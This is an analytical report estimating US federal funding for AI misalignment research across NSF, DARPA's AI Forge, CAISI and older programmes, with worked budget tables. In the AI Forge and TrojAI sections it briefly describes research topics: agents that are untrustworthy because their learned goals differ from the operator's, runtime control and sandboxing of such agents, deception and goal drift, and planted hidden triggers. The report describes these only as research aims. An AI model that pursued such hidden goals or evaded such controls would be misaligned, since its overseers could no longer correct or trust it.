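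The Georgia Tech and Cornell project is borderline because several sentences in its abstract repeat NSF's call almost word for word, including the need to monitor systems for anomalous and unsafe behaviour. The abstract appears on the page *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* on CPS-VO, a website for researchers on cyber-physical systems. An estimator who relied on the repeated sentences would mostly be classifying NSF's call. The researchers' own contribution is to combine tools from control theory, multi-agent autonomy and formal methods.

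The unsorted projects at Utah and Oregon State are the most likely to be about misalignment. In reward learning, a system infers what people want from their behaviour instead of receiving a fixed goal, and it may infer the wrong thing and pursue it competently. Refining a specification so that an agent respects human norms addresses a similar problem. Both descriptions come from talk titles, though, and a talk may cover only a small part of an award.

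The classification is based on full abstracts for 2 of the roughly 21 projects and on Adams's account of the abstract's aims for a third. For the rest, it is based on summaries, partial descriptions or titles, which are not enough to estimate the share or dollar value of misalignment research in the programme. A single synergy award could be 7.5% of the planned $20 million (calculated), so reclassifying a few projects would change the result considerably. Reading all 21 abstracts would take about an hour at three minutes each, and the awards are easy to find in Award Search because NSF required every proposal title to begin with "SLES".

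### Counting the foundation's $5 million

Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF, which NSF would pass on to research projects through the programme. NSF's call did not divide the $20 million by source. Because the funders ran the programme together, the $20 million probably includes the $5 million, which would leave $15 million of federal money. An estimate of taxpayer spending would therefore be $15 million, while an estimate of the money NSF manages would be $20 million.

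The error can grow when someone adds up spending by all funders. Suppose other funders around the world spend $80 million on the same kind of research.

| Treatment of the $5 million | Federal ($M) | Open Philanthropy ($M) | Others ($M) | Total ($M) | Federal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted once, as private money | 15 | 5 | 80 | 100 | 15% |
| Counted once, as federal money | 20 | 0 | 80 | 100 | 20% |
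| Counted under both | 20 | 5 | 80 | 105 | 19% |

The same money appears in both Open Philanthropy's list of grants and NSF's awards, so it is easy to count twice. An estimator who entered Good Ventures as a separate donor could count it a third time.

Removing the private money from a single round is harder. The federal part of the first round was $8.4 million if NSF used $2.5 million of the private money in each round, and $5.9 million if NSF used all of it in the first. The abstracts may help to show how NSF divided the money. The Nebraska and Augusta abstract ends with a note that NSF and Open Philanthropy support the research in partnership, while the Georgia Tech and Cornell abstract, from the second round, has no such note. Two abstracts are weak evidence, but an estimator could check all of them.

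The figure also depends on the year chosen. NSF planned to make standard grants rather than continuing ones, so the programme added nothing to new obligations in FY2026. If the awards were as large and as long as NSF allowed, spreading them over their terms gives about $5.7 million for FY2026, of which about $4.3 million would be federal (calculated from the planned budget).

### After the second round

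NSF had limited the programme to FY2023 and FY2024, and it has since archived the summary page, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*. Several of the grants run until September 2027, so the research continues. In their report on the February 2025 grantees' meeting, Alur and colleagues argued for an AI safety research programme that would also draw on machine learning theory, the study of foundation models and research on how people use AI. They reasoned that companies give safety less priority because it is hard to make money from, so it is a good subject for government-funded academic research.

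NSF names no successor on the archived page, though a later call on similar topics is possible. The most similar programme is a pilot that NSF and the Department of Energy supported in 2024. According to Drexel University's *Drexel Researchers Selected for Federal AI Research Pilot Program*, its five areas included making learned models more interpretable and assuring that they match societal values and obey safety guarantees. The pilot did not replace SLES, since the two overlapped in time.

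### What a programme total misses

A programme total has no sampling error and is easy to check, since two people who add up the same awards should get the same answer. However, NSF's programme boundaries do not match those of misalignment research. On the evidence above, most of the first round's projects are on other topics.

NSF also funds relevant work outside the programme. AI Analytics' *Characterizing the Meaning of Human Preferences for AI Alignment* reproduces the record of an award to the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The researchers study what people's choices between two outputs reveal about their wishes, because developers train AI systems on these choices and usually make strong assumptions about what they mean. The project passes the aim test more clearly than almost any SLES award, but its title begins "RI: Small" instead of "SLES", so a programme total leaves it out.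 A poster list on CPS-VO includes a Princeton poster on "LLM Alignment" among projects on dairy cows, apple harvesting and wildfires. The list also includes an award called "Safe Learning-Enabled Cyberphysical Systems", which belongs to a different programme despite the similar name.

Although NSF chose the SLES awards without using keywords, they are not enough on their own to measure the recall of a keyword search. All 11 titles from the first round contain "safe" or "safety", because NSF asked for safety, and none contains "alignment". A search for "safe*" would therefore appear to have perfect recall, even though it could miss the Massachusetts award. A title search for "alignment" would find the Massachusetts award but none of the 11. A fair test would also need awards from general calls, where applicants had no reason to use the programme's vocabulary.

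## Defence, intelligence and standards money, and the AI Forge programme

The methods described so far work best at NSF, which publishes an abstract for each grant. The Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and NIST also pay for research that bears on misalignment, but outsiders can see much less of it. A defence contract may be described only as "AI assurance research" (an invented example). Without a stated aim, a reader who applies the aim test strictly would exclude the contract, while a reader who trusts the label would count all of it.

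Some of the money never appears in a public database. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing paper for a January hearing, says that the Department of Energy's Office of Science funds AI research, including classified national security projects, but gives no amount. Outsiders also have no known set of classified awards they could use to correct an estimate.

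Defence agencies account for $805.6 million of the unclassified AI research spending that NITRD reports for FY2024. Each 1% of that sum counted as misalignment research would add about $8 million to an estimate, more than the $6.9 million that the Federation of American Scientists' shares imply for all interpretability research at CISE in FY2021. A small error in the assumed defence share can therefore change the total by more than the amount found through a careful count at NSF.

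Research by government staff is also missing from award records, even when it is unclassified. If NIST had 20 researchers working on tests for misaligned behaviour at a full annual cost of $300,000 each (assumed values), it would spend $6 million a year without making an award. An estimator would have to look for such work in agency budgets and the staff's published papers.

### From the AI Action Plan to AI Forge

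The White House's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, recommended that DARPA lead a technology programme with CAISI and NSF on AI interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. The House Science Committee explains these as understanding how AI systems work, keeping them under human control, and withstanding attacks from adversaries such as China. A White House plan cannot provide money, so there was no spending to count until an agency committed funds.

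The organisers of the resulting programme, AI Forge, held a workshop in January 2026 with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies, who agreed on a list of research problems. DARPA and NSF announced the programme on 1 June, in collaboration with CAISI. *AI Forge*, DARPA's guide for university teams, argues that the programme is needed because the military needs systems that work in life-or-death situations and act faster than people can supervise, but companies see no immediate profit in solving the problems this raises. DARPA hopes the programme will reduce the risk enough for companies to invest in the same research later.

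On the day of the launch, DARPA also asked universities to describe what they could contribute. The request, *AI Forge Program* (2026), describes university-led projects, called Project Ventures, that last up to one year and cost from $750,000 to $3 million or more. DARPA expected to make several awards a year. It received nearly 130 responses, but no university won money by responding, because the request was for information and not for proposals.

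The launch announcement, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), gives no total budget, so annual spending has to be estimated from the project sizes. Assuming "several" awards means four to eight, the programme would cost $3 million to $24 million a year. *About AI Forge*, by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website, gives a first-cycle budget cap of $1.5 million, apparently for each project, including labour and overhead. Four to eight projects at that cap would cost $6 million to $12 million.

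Universities have to estimate the cloud computing or model credits they need, but leave them out of the main budget. If a $1.5 million project also used $500,000 of credits (an assumed value), its budget would omit a quarter of the total cost. The credits would be federal spending if an agency bought them and private spending if an AI company donated them.

The nonprofit Riverside Research administers the programme. It issues the calls and passes the applications to a Governing Council, which chooses the teams that will present at a "Pitch Day" and then picks the winners. Each university may submit one abstract per cycle, on one challenge. Every winning project will therefore be tied to a specific challenge, which makes the projects easier to classify than most defence research. Projects run for 12 months and end with a demonstration to the council.

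In late August 2026 the AI Forge site listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes. Applications for the first cycle had closed, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge*. The forum's home page, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, has since added a fourth research area, AI assurance, and lists nine challenges for a second cycle. The next schedule is due on 23 October. On the August evidence, the programme had not yet contributed to university research, although DARPA may already have committed money to the administrator.

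### Sorting the fifteen challenges

DARPA's guide for the first cycle lists 15 challenges, five in each of three "thrusts". The table shows a judgement, based on DARPA's descriptions, of where each challenge fits in the categories used for NSF's safety programme.

| Thrust | Challenge | What DARPA wants | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Causal interpretability for predictive diagnostics | Find which internal mechanisms cause a decision, so that operators can predict and audit it | Adjacent |
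| Interpretability | Analysis of long-horizon failures | Trace a failure to its cause after many steps, without access to the model's internals | Adjacent |
| Interpretability | Automated interpretability at scale | Generate explanations automatically and check that they are true | Adjacent |
| Interpretability | Interpretability of AI agents | Explain why an agent chose a sequence of actions, including how it formed its goals | Misalignment (borderline) |
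| Interpretability | Evaluation of AI for scientific discovery | Check the results of systems that know more than human experts | Adjacent |
| Control | Verifiable steerability | Models that keep to what the operator intended | Misalignment |
| Control | Provenance | A record of where each part of a system came from | Adjacent |
| Control | Secure sandboxing | Limits on what an agent can do | Misalignment |
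| Control | Runtime control | Correction of an agent that departs from the operator's intent | Misalignment |
| Control | Predictive evaluation | Tests that forecast how an agent will behave in use | Misalignment (borderline) |
| Robustness | Compromised training data | Models that resist tampered data and hidden triggers | Adjacent |
| Robustness | Adaptive adversaries | Defences against attackers who learn from repeated attempts | Other |
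| Robustness | Multi-agent systems | Groups of agents that keep working when an attacker has taken over some of them | Adjacent |
| Robustness | Continual learning | Systems that learn from new data without letting attackers corrupt them | Other |
| Robustness | Benchmarking | Credible measurements of resistance to attack | Other |

DARPA uses "AI control" more broadly than many researchers do, to mean any technique for building systems that reliably carry out human intent. That would include much of what other people call alignment. The narrower meaning, keeping a system within bounds even if nobody trusts it, best fits the sandboxing challenge, where DARPA explains that an agent may be untrustworthy because its learned goals differ from what its operator wanted. DARPA also describes misalignment in the steerability challenge, where it attributes many AI failures to training objectives that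 do not capture what people want, or to abilities that generalise badly to new situations.

Even so, a project under one of these headings may not be about misalignment. The steerability challenge also covers models that recognise the limits of their own competence and ask a person for help. A project on that part alone might study only how well a model estimates its chance of error, which is a question of skill. The predictive evaluation challenge covers deception and drifting goals together with ordinary performance, so only some of its projects will pass the aim test.

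Most of the interpretability challenges could be counted as misalignment research or excluded, for a similar reason. DARPA wants causal interpretability mainly to help operators see why a model made a decision, and secondarily to extract new scientific ideas from models trained on scientific data. A tool for the first purpose could reveal a model's hidden goal, but a project on the second would contribute to physics or biology. The challenge on scientific discovery raises a central problem of alignment research, how people can supervise work they cannot fully evaluate, but DARPA's stated aim is to make scientific results correct and reproducible.

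The robustness challenges assume an outside adversary, and none of them passes the aim test. The challenge on tampered training data comes closest to misalignment because DARPA wants tests that can detect a hidden trigger's effects even if nobody can find the bad data. Such tests might also detect unwanted behaviour that arose in training by accident.

The programme's projects can pass the aim test even if DARPA mainly wants reliable weapons and intelligence tools, because the test depends on the failure the researchers study, not on who will use the results. A project on agents that depart from their operator's intent is misalignment research whether the operator is an army or a hospital. The military purpose matters more for the use test, because a method designed for a particular mission may be less useful elsewhere. DARPA reduces that concern by requiring the projects to be fundamental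 research and expecting teams to release their results under permissive open-source licences.

To see how much the sorting matters, suppose AI Forge funds fifteen projects of $1 million each, one per challenge (assumed values).

| Counting rule | Projects | Amount ($M) |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, without borderline cases | 3 | 3 |
| Misalignment, with borderline cases | 5 | 5 |
| Every interpretability and control project | 10 | 10 |
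| Misalignment and adjacent | 12 | 12 |
| Every project | 15 | 15 |

Strict and generous definitions of misalignment research would give estimates that differ by a factor of five for this programme alone. The actual ratio will depend on which challenges attract winning proposals, which the list doesn't show. If the Governing Council chose mostly robustness projects, the total under the strict definition could be zero.

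The second cycle will make comparisons harder. The control thrust still has a third of the challenges (three of nine), but one of them, on controlling autonomous research and experimentation, has no direct counterpart among the original 15 titles. Checking the scientific work of systems that exceed human expertise has moved from interpretability to the new assurance thrust, so an estimator who counted everything labelled "interpretability" would drop that topic between cycles even if universities kept doing the same research. DARPA plans to revise the challenges every six months, so classifying each project is safer than relying on the thrusts.

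### What a database records when one organisation distributes the money

DARPA's request for information asked universities how quickly they could sign a subaward with a prime contractor, and GovSignals describes Riverside Research negotiating subcontracts with the winners. The main federal record of AI Forge money will therefore probably show a payment to the administrator and not list the universities as direct recipients.

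Suppose DARPA signs one $20 million agreement with an administrator, which pays ten universities $1.5 million each and spends $5 million running the programme. Suppose also that four of the ten projects pass the aim test.

| What the analyst adds up | Records | Total ($M) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct awards to universities | 0 | 0 |
| The main award to the administrator | 1 | 20 |
| Subawards, if the administrator reports them all | 10 | 15 |
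| Subawards, if the administrator reports six | 6 | 9 |
| Main award and all subawards together | 11 | 35 |
| Subawards that pass the aim test | 4 | 6 |

The $35 million counts the universities' $15 million twice, since it is already in the main award. The $20 million is a correct total for the programme but includes administration and six projects on other topics. Misalignment research received $6 million, and an analyst can find that figure only if the subaward records are complete and their descriptions are informative. Such records are less likely if the agreement is an other transaction, because agencies report those inconsistently.

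Even a full-page description in the main record might not help to classify the projects. The agency has to sign an agreement with the administrator before the administrator can sign subcontracts, so the description may have been written before the Governing Council chose any winners. It could list the three thrusts without giving the split between them. The timing of the money can also mislead. If DARPA obligated the full $20 million in September 2026 and the universities began work in January 2027, the spending data would show the full amount in FY2026, before any university had done any research.

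AI Forge is run jointly, which creates another risk of double counting. GovSignals lists 13 government sponsors, including NSF, CAISI, the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the spy agencies, but the list does not show which of them pay. If NSF transferred $5 million to DARPA for the programme, both NSF's AI total and DARPA's award to the administrator could include that money. An estimator who then added NSF's $5 million to the $20 million would overstate the programme by a quarter.

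The programme's website may become the best starting point. GovSignals says the platform will hold published information about each project and its demonstrated results. If the site names every winner and its challenge, an estimator can classify the projects and then look up the amounts in the subaward data. An estimator can't use the current list of 129 institutions this way, because those universities have only joined the forum.

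### Earlier defence and intelligence programmes

DARPA funded related research long before AI Forge. DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* puts the agency's spending on the AI Next campaign, which began in 2018, at more than $2 billion. DARPA also counts more than 30 programmes that explore AI techniques, with explanation and assurance as one theme alongside symbolic reasoning, statistical machine learning and others. A later initiative, AI Forward, focuses on making AI systems trustworthy. If 1% of the $2 billion had gone to misalignment research (an assumed share), that would be $20 million, as much as NSF planned for all of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems.

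A better estimate requires going through the individual programmes. Four of them show how the definitions apply.

| Programme | Agency | Announced | Purpose | Strict definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI (XAI) | DARPA | 2016 | Learned models that can explain their decisions to users | No | Yes |
| Assured Autonomy | DARPA | 2017 | Continuing assurance for vehicles and other machines that learn | No | Yes |
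| Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) | DARPA | 2019 | Defences against inputs that an attacker has altered to fool a model | No | Yes |
| TrojAI | IARPA | 2019 | Detection of hidden triggers that someone has planted in a trained model | Disputed | Yes |

The strict definition is the aim test, and the broad one counts all trustworthy AI research. XAI, which ran from 2017 to 2021, studied interpretability for users who need to know why a model reached its answer. Assured Autonomy is similar to most of the NSF safety awards and also used the term "learning-enabled" for machines with learned parts. GARD studied classical adversarial robustness.

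TrojAI is the hardest to classify. A planted trigger, such as a small sticker on a road sign, can make an otherwise normal model give an answer the attacker chose. The model is competently doing something its user did not want, which fits the definition of misalignment. However, a person planted the behaviour, so the problem is more like sabotage by a supplier than a training process that went wrong. IARPA's stated purpose was to protect against such sabotage. A strict reader should probably leave the programme out but list it separately, because a method that finds planted triggers might also find hidden behaviour that nobody planted. Someone using the use test would count it.

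Budgets for these programmes are easier to find at DARPA than at IARPA. DARPA's yearly budget justifications to Congress list planned amounts for many individual programmes, so an estimator could add up the lines for GARD or XAI across the years. The total would reflect plans rather than obligations, and would include money for contractors who test the researchers' methods. The government keeps intelligence budgets secret below the overall totals, so IARPA has no equivalent public list. Some of its contracts appear in spending data, often through another agency that signs them on its behalf, but an analyst has to know the programme's name to look for them.

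Whether these programmes are counted also affects the trend. All four began before 2020, and the oldest ended in 2021. Under the broad definition, federal spending was already substantial before ChatGPT, and AI Forge partly replaces earlier work. Under a strict definition, there is almost no defence spending on misalignment until AI Forge makes its first awards, when it starts suddenly. Both descriptions can be accurate because they cover different kinds of research.

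### What Congress gave CAISI for 2026

CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST, is the federal office that people most often associate with AI safety. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured it and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The AI Forge home page now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Anyone searching budget documents for the centre needs all three names.

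Its FY2026 money comes from *Public Law 119–74* (Congress, 2026), enacted on 23 January, which funds the Commerce Department and the main science agencies. The detailed amounts for NIST's AI work are in the accompanying explanatory statement. Section 4 of the bill, reproduced in the Congressional Record (2026), gives that statement the same effect on the allocation of funds as a House-Senate conference report.

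Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, an article on a budget news site, quotes Congress as directing "no less than $55,000,000" to NIST's AI research and measurement science, and "up to $10,000,000" to expanding NIST's AI work through CAISI. The $55 million figure that circulates in trade articles is therefore a minimum for the whole of NIST rather than for CAISI alone. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) also reports that Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the centre.

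Treating the $55 million as CAISI's budget would overstate it at least 5.5 times. The wording also allows NIST to give the centre less than $10 million. However, the statement bars agencies from reducing listed activities without the committees' approval, so NIST would need that approval to cut its AI research below $55 million. The $10 million appears to be part of the $55 million, which would leave at least $45 million for NIST's other AI work. The $55 million minimum is about 5% of the $1.2 billion that NIST's account for scientific and technical research received in total.

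The explanatory statement does not say how much of the $10 million is for research. Congress wanted the centre to advance "research, standards, and testing" together, and the tasks that Lutnick set in 2025 suggest that research is the smallest of these. According to the House Science Committee, the centre is to

- act as industry's main contact in government for AI testing and research;
- evaluate AI capabilities and risks to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons;
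- lead evaluations of American and foreign systems;
- help other agencies to develop and run evaluations;
- make voluntary agreements with AI companies;
- work with NIST on guidelines and represent American interests in international standards.

None of these tasks explicitly concerns systems that pursue the wrong goals. A test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon measures the model's knowledge, and the danger comes from the person using it. The centre's staff can still study misaligned behaviour as part of an evaluation, and they contributed to the AI Forge challenges. Assuming a tenth of the centre's maximum funding went to such work, it would come to $1 million a year. A strict estimate could therefore reasonably include from zero to a few million dollars, while a broad one covering all of NIST's work on trustworthy AI might include the full $55 million.

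Government employees would do most of this work, so it would not appear in a search of awards. For a strict total, it is defensible to list the centre separately with its $10 million maximum and leave it out of the sum until NIST publishes a breakdown. Adding the whole amount would count industry contacts and standards work as research.

### Authorised and appropriated money

In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would put the centre into law. According to Roll Call, the bill would authorise $20 million a year from FY2027 to FY2032. The committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* lists it as the AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363. The bill would also rename the centre again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the initials CAISI.

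An authorisation allows an agency to run a programme and usually states how much Congress may later provide for it, but it does not provide any money. The appropriations committees decide the funding each year, and they can give less than the authorised amount or nothing.

| Measure | Amount a year ($M) | Status | Money it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY2026 appropriation | Up to 10 | Law since January 2026 | Up to $10 million |
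| H.R. 9363 | 20 | Passed by the House Science Committee in June 2026 | None |
| Amendment by Jay Obernolte | 100 | Withdrawn | None |

The bill would allow Congress to spend $120 million over six years, and an amendment by its Republican sponsor, Obernolte, would have allowed $600 million (both calculated). Obernolte called $20 million a year insufficient for the centre's responsibilities, but withdrew the amendment after acknowledging that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher amount but did not want the question to endanger the bill.

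If Congress passed the bill and then appropriated the full $20 million, the centre would have twice its FY2026 maximum. Entering the $20 million for FY2027 now would count money that Congress may never appropriate, and entering $120 million would also put six years of funding into one. The bill's amounts are for the whole centre, so even full funding would not show how much the centre spends on misalignment research.

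## Published estimates of the federal share

The federal share is US federal spending on AI safety research divided by spending on it from all sources. Both amounts have to follow the same definition. If an estimator counts NSF's research on self-driving cars in the federal amount, the total has to include what car companies spend on the same problem. The table uses assumed amounts to show what happens when the definitions differ.

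| | Other funders, narrow definition: $100M | Other funders, broad definition: $500M |
|---|---|---|
| Federal money, narrow definition: $5M | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| Federal money, broad definition: $50M | 33.3% | 9.1% |

The federal share is 4.8% or 9.1% when the federal amount and the total use matching definitions, but mismatched definitions can make it as low as 1% or as high as 33%. Comparing one year of federal spending with a total of multi-year budgets also distorts the share.

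### McAleese's totals for 2023

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023, updated January 2025), by Stephen McAleese, adds up what the main funders of AI safety spend. It covers only work on reducing risks from advanced AI, such as threats to humanity's survival, and leaves out fairness, privacy, disinformation and effects on jobs. It does not give a federal share, but its figures are detailed enough to calculate one.

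| Source | 2023 ($M) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 46 | Its public grants database |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by the investor Jaan Tallinn | 30 | Its published grants |
| Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants | 4.3 | About two thirds of all its grants that year |
| AI companies | 32 | A model of staff costs |
| Total (calculated) | 112.3 | |

The definition limits the subject of the work but not the type of activity. McAleese's examples of Open Philanthropy's grants include $6.9 million for Epoch AI, which he lists among organisations that do non-technical work, and $245,000 for a training programme. The $112.3 million is therefore larger than these funders' spending on misalignment research.

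The $32 million figure for companies is the least direct. McAleese estimated the number of safety researchers at each company, multiplied it by a typical salary and roughly doubled the result to cover benefits, offices and computing. He based the doubling on the tax returns of two nonprofits, whose total expenses were 1.6 and 3.3 times their wages.

| Company | Safety staff | Cost per person | Estimated spending ($M) |
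|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 5–20 | $400,000 | 1.6–15 |
| OpenAI | 5–20 | $600,000 | 2.9–20 |
| Anthropic | 10–40 | $600,000 | 6.2–32 |
| Conjecture, a British startup | 5–15 | $300,000 | 1.2–5.5 |

The overall range is $19 million to $54 million. It is narrower than the sum of the rows' ranges because the four companies are unlikely to all be at the low end or all at the high end. McAleese thought the figure was probably conservative, since AI companies spend far more on computing than nonprofits do.

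He built another model for academic research, with a low bound of $220,000 and a high bound of $64 million. The low bound includes only academics connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good and that started much of the early work on AI risk. The high bound adds all other academics. His best guess was $1 million a year, or $11 million in 2023 including the $10 million that NSF announced for its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme.

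| Academic research in 2023 ($M) | All sources ($M) | Academic share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 (low bound) | 112.5 | 0.2% |
| 1 (best guess without the NSF programme) | 113.3 | 0.9% |
| 11 (best guess with the NSF programme) | 123.3 | 9% |
| 64 (high bound) | 176.3 | 36% |

All of these percentages are calculated. The 9% is fairly stable when other inputs change. The low and high ends of the company range give 10% and 8%. The Effective Altruism Forum version of the overview also counts $2 million from individual donors and members of a giving pledge, which leaves the share at about 9%.

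### Why 9% is not the federal share

The 9% is the share of academic research, and the US government does not fund all of it. Of the five academic groups McAleese lists as examples, one is at the University of Cambridge and another is in Prague. American universities also use their own funds and money from donors, states and companies. The safest reading is that none of the $1 million is known to be federal.

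Part of the NSF money came from Open Philanthropy. If that part was $2.5 million of the $10 million in 2023, the federal share falls to about 6%. The total may count that $2.5 million twice, but removing the duplicate would change the share by less than half a percentage point.

Other overlaps are equally small. The Long-Term Future Fund received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023. McAleese subtracted such transfers in his chart of funding by year, but it is unclear whether he also did so for the $46 million. If he did not, the 9% should be 9.2%.

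The mismatch in definitions matters much more. From NSF's synopsis, McAleese understood the programme to cover adversarial robustness, anomaly detection, interpretability and "maybe deceptive alignment", and he counted all of it. Only one of the 11 projects NSF funded in 2023 passes the aim test, and it is borderline. If that project is the average size of $1 million, with three quarters of the money federal, the federal amount would be about $0.75 million and the federal share 0.7%.

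That figure is also inconsistent because it applies the strict test only to NSF. Assuming half of the other $112.3 million passed the test, the share would be 1.3%. To replace that assumption with a count, someone would have to read the descriptions of several hundred philanthropic grants and determine how company researchers divide their time.

### What the 2024 tables enter for NSF

The comments under McAleese's post contain two tables of AI safety funding in 2024. A reader compiled one in advance, partly from the post, and McAleese later compiled the other from actual grants. The two tables' entries for NSF differ by a factor of two.

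| Source | Reader's projection ($M) | McAleese's later count ($M) |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 80 | 63.6 |
| Future of Life Institute | 30 | 5 |
| AI companies' own research | 30 | Not included |
| UK government taskforce | 20 | Not included |
| Jaan Tallinn or his fund | 20 | 13.2 |
| NSF | 5 | 10 |
| OpenAI's grants to outside researchers | Not included | 9.9 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 2 | 4 |
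| AI Safety Fund, paid for by AI companies | Not included | 3 |
| Others | 2 | 2.5 |
| Total | 189 | 111.2 |
| NSF's share (calculated) | 2.6% | 9.0% |

The reader did not explain the $5 million figure for NSF. It would be right if all of Open Philanthropy's $5 million had gone into that year's awards, leaving NSF to pay the other half. Putting $5 million into McAleese's table lowers NSF's share to 4.7%, so the NSF entry accounts for about two thirds of the gap and the other rows account for the rest. The reader also doubted that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had received a very large cryptocurrency donation, would spend close to $30 million, and McAleese later put its spending at $5 million.

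Neither table has a row for other federal awards, and the reader's table marks academia as "considered separately". Grants that NSF made for misalignment research through its ordinary programmes therefore appear in neither.

### The argument for counting adjacent work

McAleese's high bound reflects the argument in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020) that much work on verification, auditing and transparency helps AI safety even when people do it for other reasons, and that academia is so large that even a small useful fraction adds up. Early counts of the field were tiny, and one that put global spending at $9.09 million left out people who did such work for other reasons.

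The calculation starts from an estimate of 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI. It then estimates the fraction whose work is relevant to controlling very advanced systems:

relevant fraction = C × CS × SL + S × SL

C is the share of AI research that is on capabilities, and CS is the share of that research that also helps make present-day systems safe. S is the share of AI research that is directly about present-day safety. SL is the share of present-day safety work that carries over to advanced systems.

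If C is 90%, CS is 5%, S is 2% and SL is 10% (all assumed values), the relevant fraction is 0.0045 + 0.002 = 0.65%, or 585 of 90,000 researchers. The essay then treats this work as 80% less effective than work explicitly about advanced AI, which leaves the equivalent of 117 people. For comparison, it counts 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, since late 2018, about 37 of them full-time. It concludes that academia's contribution is at least of the same order as that of effective altruists, although its interval is extremely wide.

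The estimate depends largely on whether people can make much progress on a problem they are not trying to solve. A commenter named Buck gave the essay's estimate about a 30% chance of being roughly right. He thought that alignment needs focused attention and that effective altruists did about 70% of the value-weighted work, which would imply a discount well above 80%. He also noted that the essay listed nine items of useful academic work from two decades, but rated two pieces of dedicated safety research from the previous year as more significant. Another commenter guessed that working without the problem in mind might reduce a project's usefulness by anywhere from 10% to 98%.

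Other objections concern the direction of the research. One commenter said that most mainstream work speeds up capabilities at least as much as safety. Another, who deploys AI models in hospital radiology clinics, said that over 90% of research on explaining models has very little value for understanding how they work. The essayist later wrote that the numbers were probably wrong but the argument was sound.

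McAleese replied that he was fairly sure philanthropy funded most of the academic alignment groups he had named, so counting their work as academic funding would credit universities and governments with Open Philanthropy's grants. For example, Open Philanthropy gave about $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The essay avoids this problem by classing safety research at universities as effective altruist work, but it counts people rather than dollars, so it doesn't show who pays for the rest.

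This reply covers dedicated groups and doesn't settle how to treat an NSF robustness grant. The Federation of American Scientists' shares imply that CISE spends about $28 million a year on interpretability and robustness. The table applies different discounts to that amount. Its last column applies the same discount to adjacent work funded by companies and other governments, assumed to total $280 million a year.

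| Discount on adjacent work | NSF money counted ($M) | Share if only NSF's adjacent work counts | Share if everyone's adjacent work counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 20% | 6.7% |
| 80% | 5.6 | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| 98% | 0.56 | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The denominators start from the $112.3 million for 2023. Without a discount, counting adjacent work only when the federal government pays for it makes the share three times higher. McAleese's 36% has the same flaw and is too high even as an estimate of academia's share, because his high bound includes mainstream academic research while his company figure covers only dedicated safety teams.

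### Government money from other countries

According to a July 2026 data study of the history of AI safety, government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. The study documents 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, including 79 grants and programme budgets worth $763.6 million. Eight government entries make up $339 million of that total (calculated).

| Government body | Country | Amount ($M) | What the amount covers |
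|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute and its predecessor taskforce | UK | 159.0 | £100 million for the taskforce, and the Alignment Project's research grants |
| Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | UK | 74.0 | Budget of its Safeguarded AI programme |
| AI Safety Institute | Canada | 36.5 | Five-year budget |
| NSF | US | 20.0 | Planned budget of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems |
| AI Safety Institute | Australia | 19.7 | Four-year budget |
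| AI Safety Institute at NIST, now CAISI | US | 10.0 | Entry for 2024 |
| DARPA | US | 10.0 | One year of its programme on deceptive inputs, GARD |
| AI Office | European Union | 9.8 | Funding for AI safety work |

The US entries total $40 million, which is 12% of the government money and 5% of all the money in the dataset (calculated). The UK accounts for 69% of the government money, so the conclusion mostly describes British rather than US federal spending.

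Even the $40 million includes money that should not count as US federal spending on misalignment research. The NSF budget includes $5 million from Open Philanthropy, an overlap noted in the study. GARD fails the aim test, as does most of CAISI's work, which leaves part of NSF's $15 million. However, the study omits NSF's ordinary grants, including any that pass the test, and gives no amount for IARPA's TrojAI programme.

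Whether governments outspend philanthropy depends on which period and which philanthropic grants are counted. Over all years, philanthropy leads in the dataset, by $415 million to $339 million. Since 2022, governments account for about 59% of the money (calculated). But the government entries include budgets that agencies will spend over several years, while the philanthropic entries are mainly grants identified one by one. Open Philanthropy's annual totals add up to $304.5 million, compared with $176.8 million in the dataset. Using the higher figure lowers the US share of the dataset from 5.2% to 4.5%.

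There are at least three figures for Open Philanthropy in 2024. The July study records about $28 million for technical safety and cites the organisation's own figure of about $50 million, while McAleese counted $63.6 million for AI safety as a whole. Using these figures in McAleese's 2024 table would make NSF's share 13%, 10% and 9% respectively.

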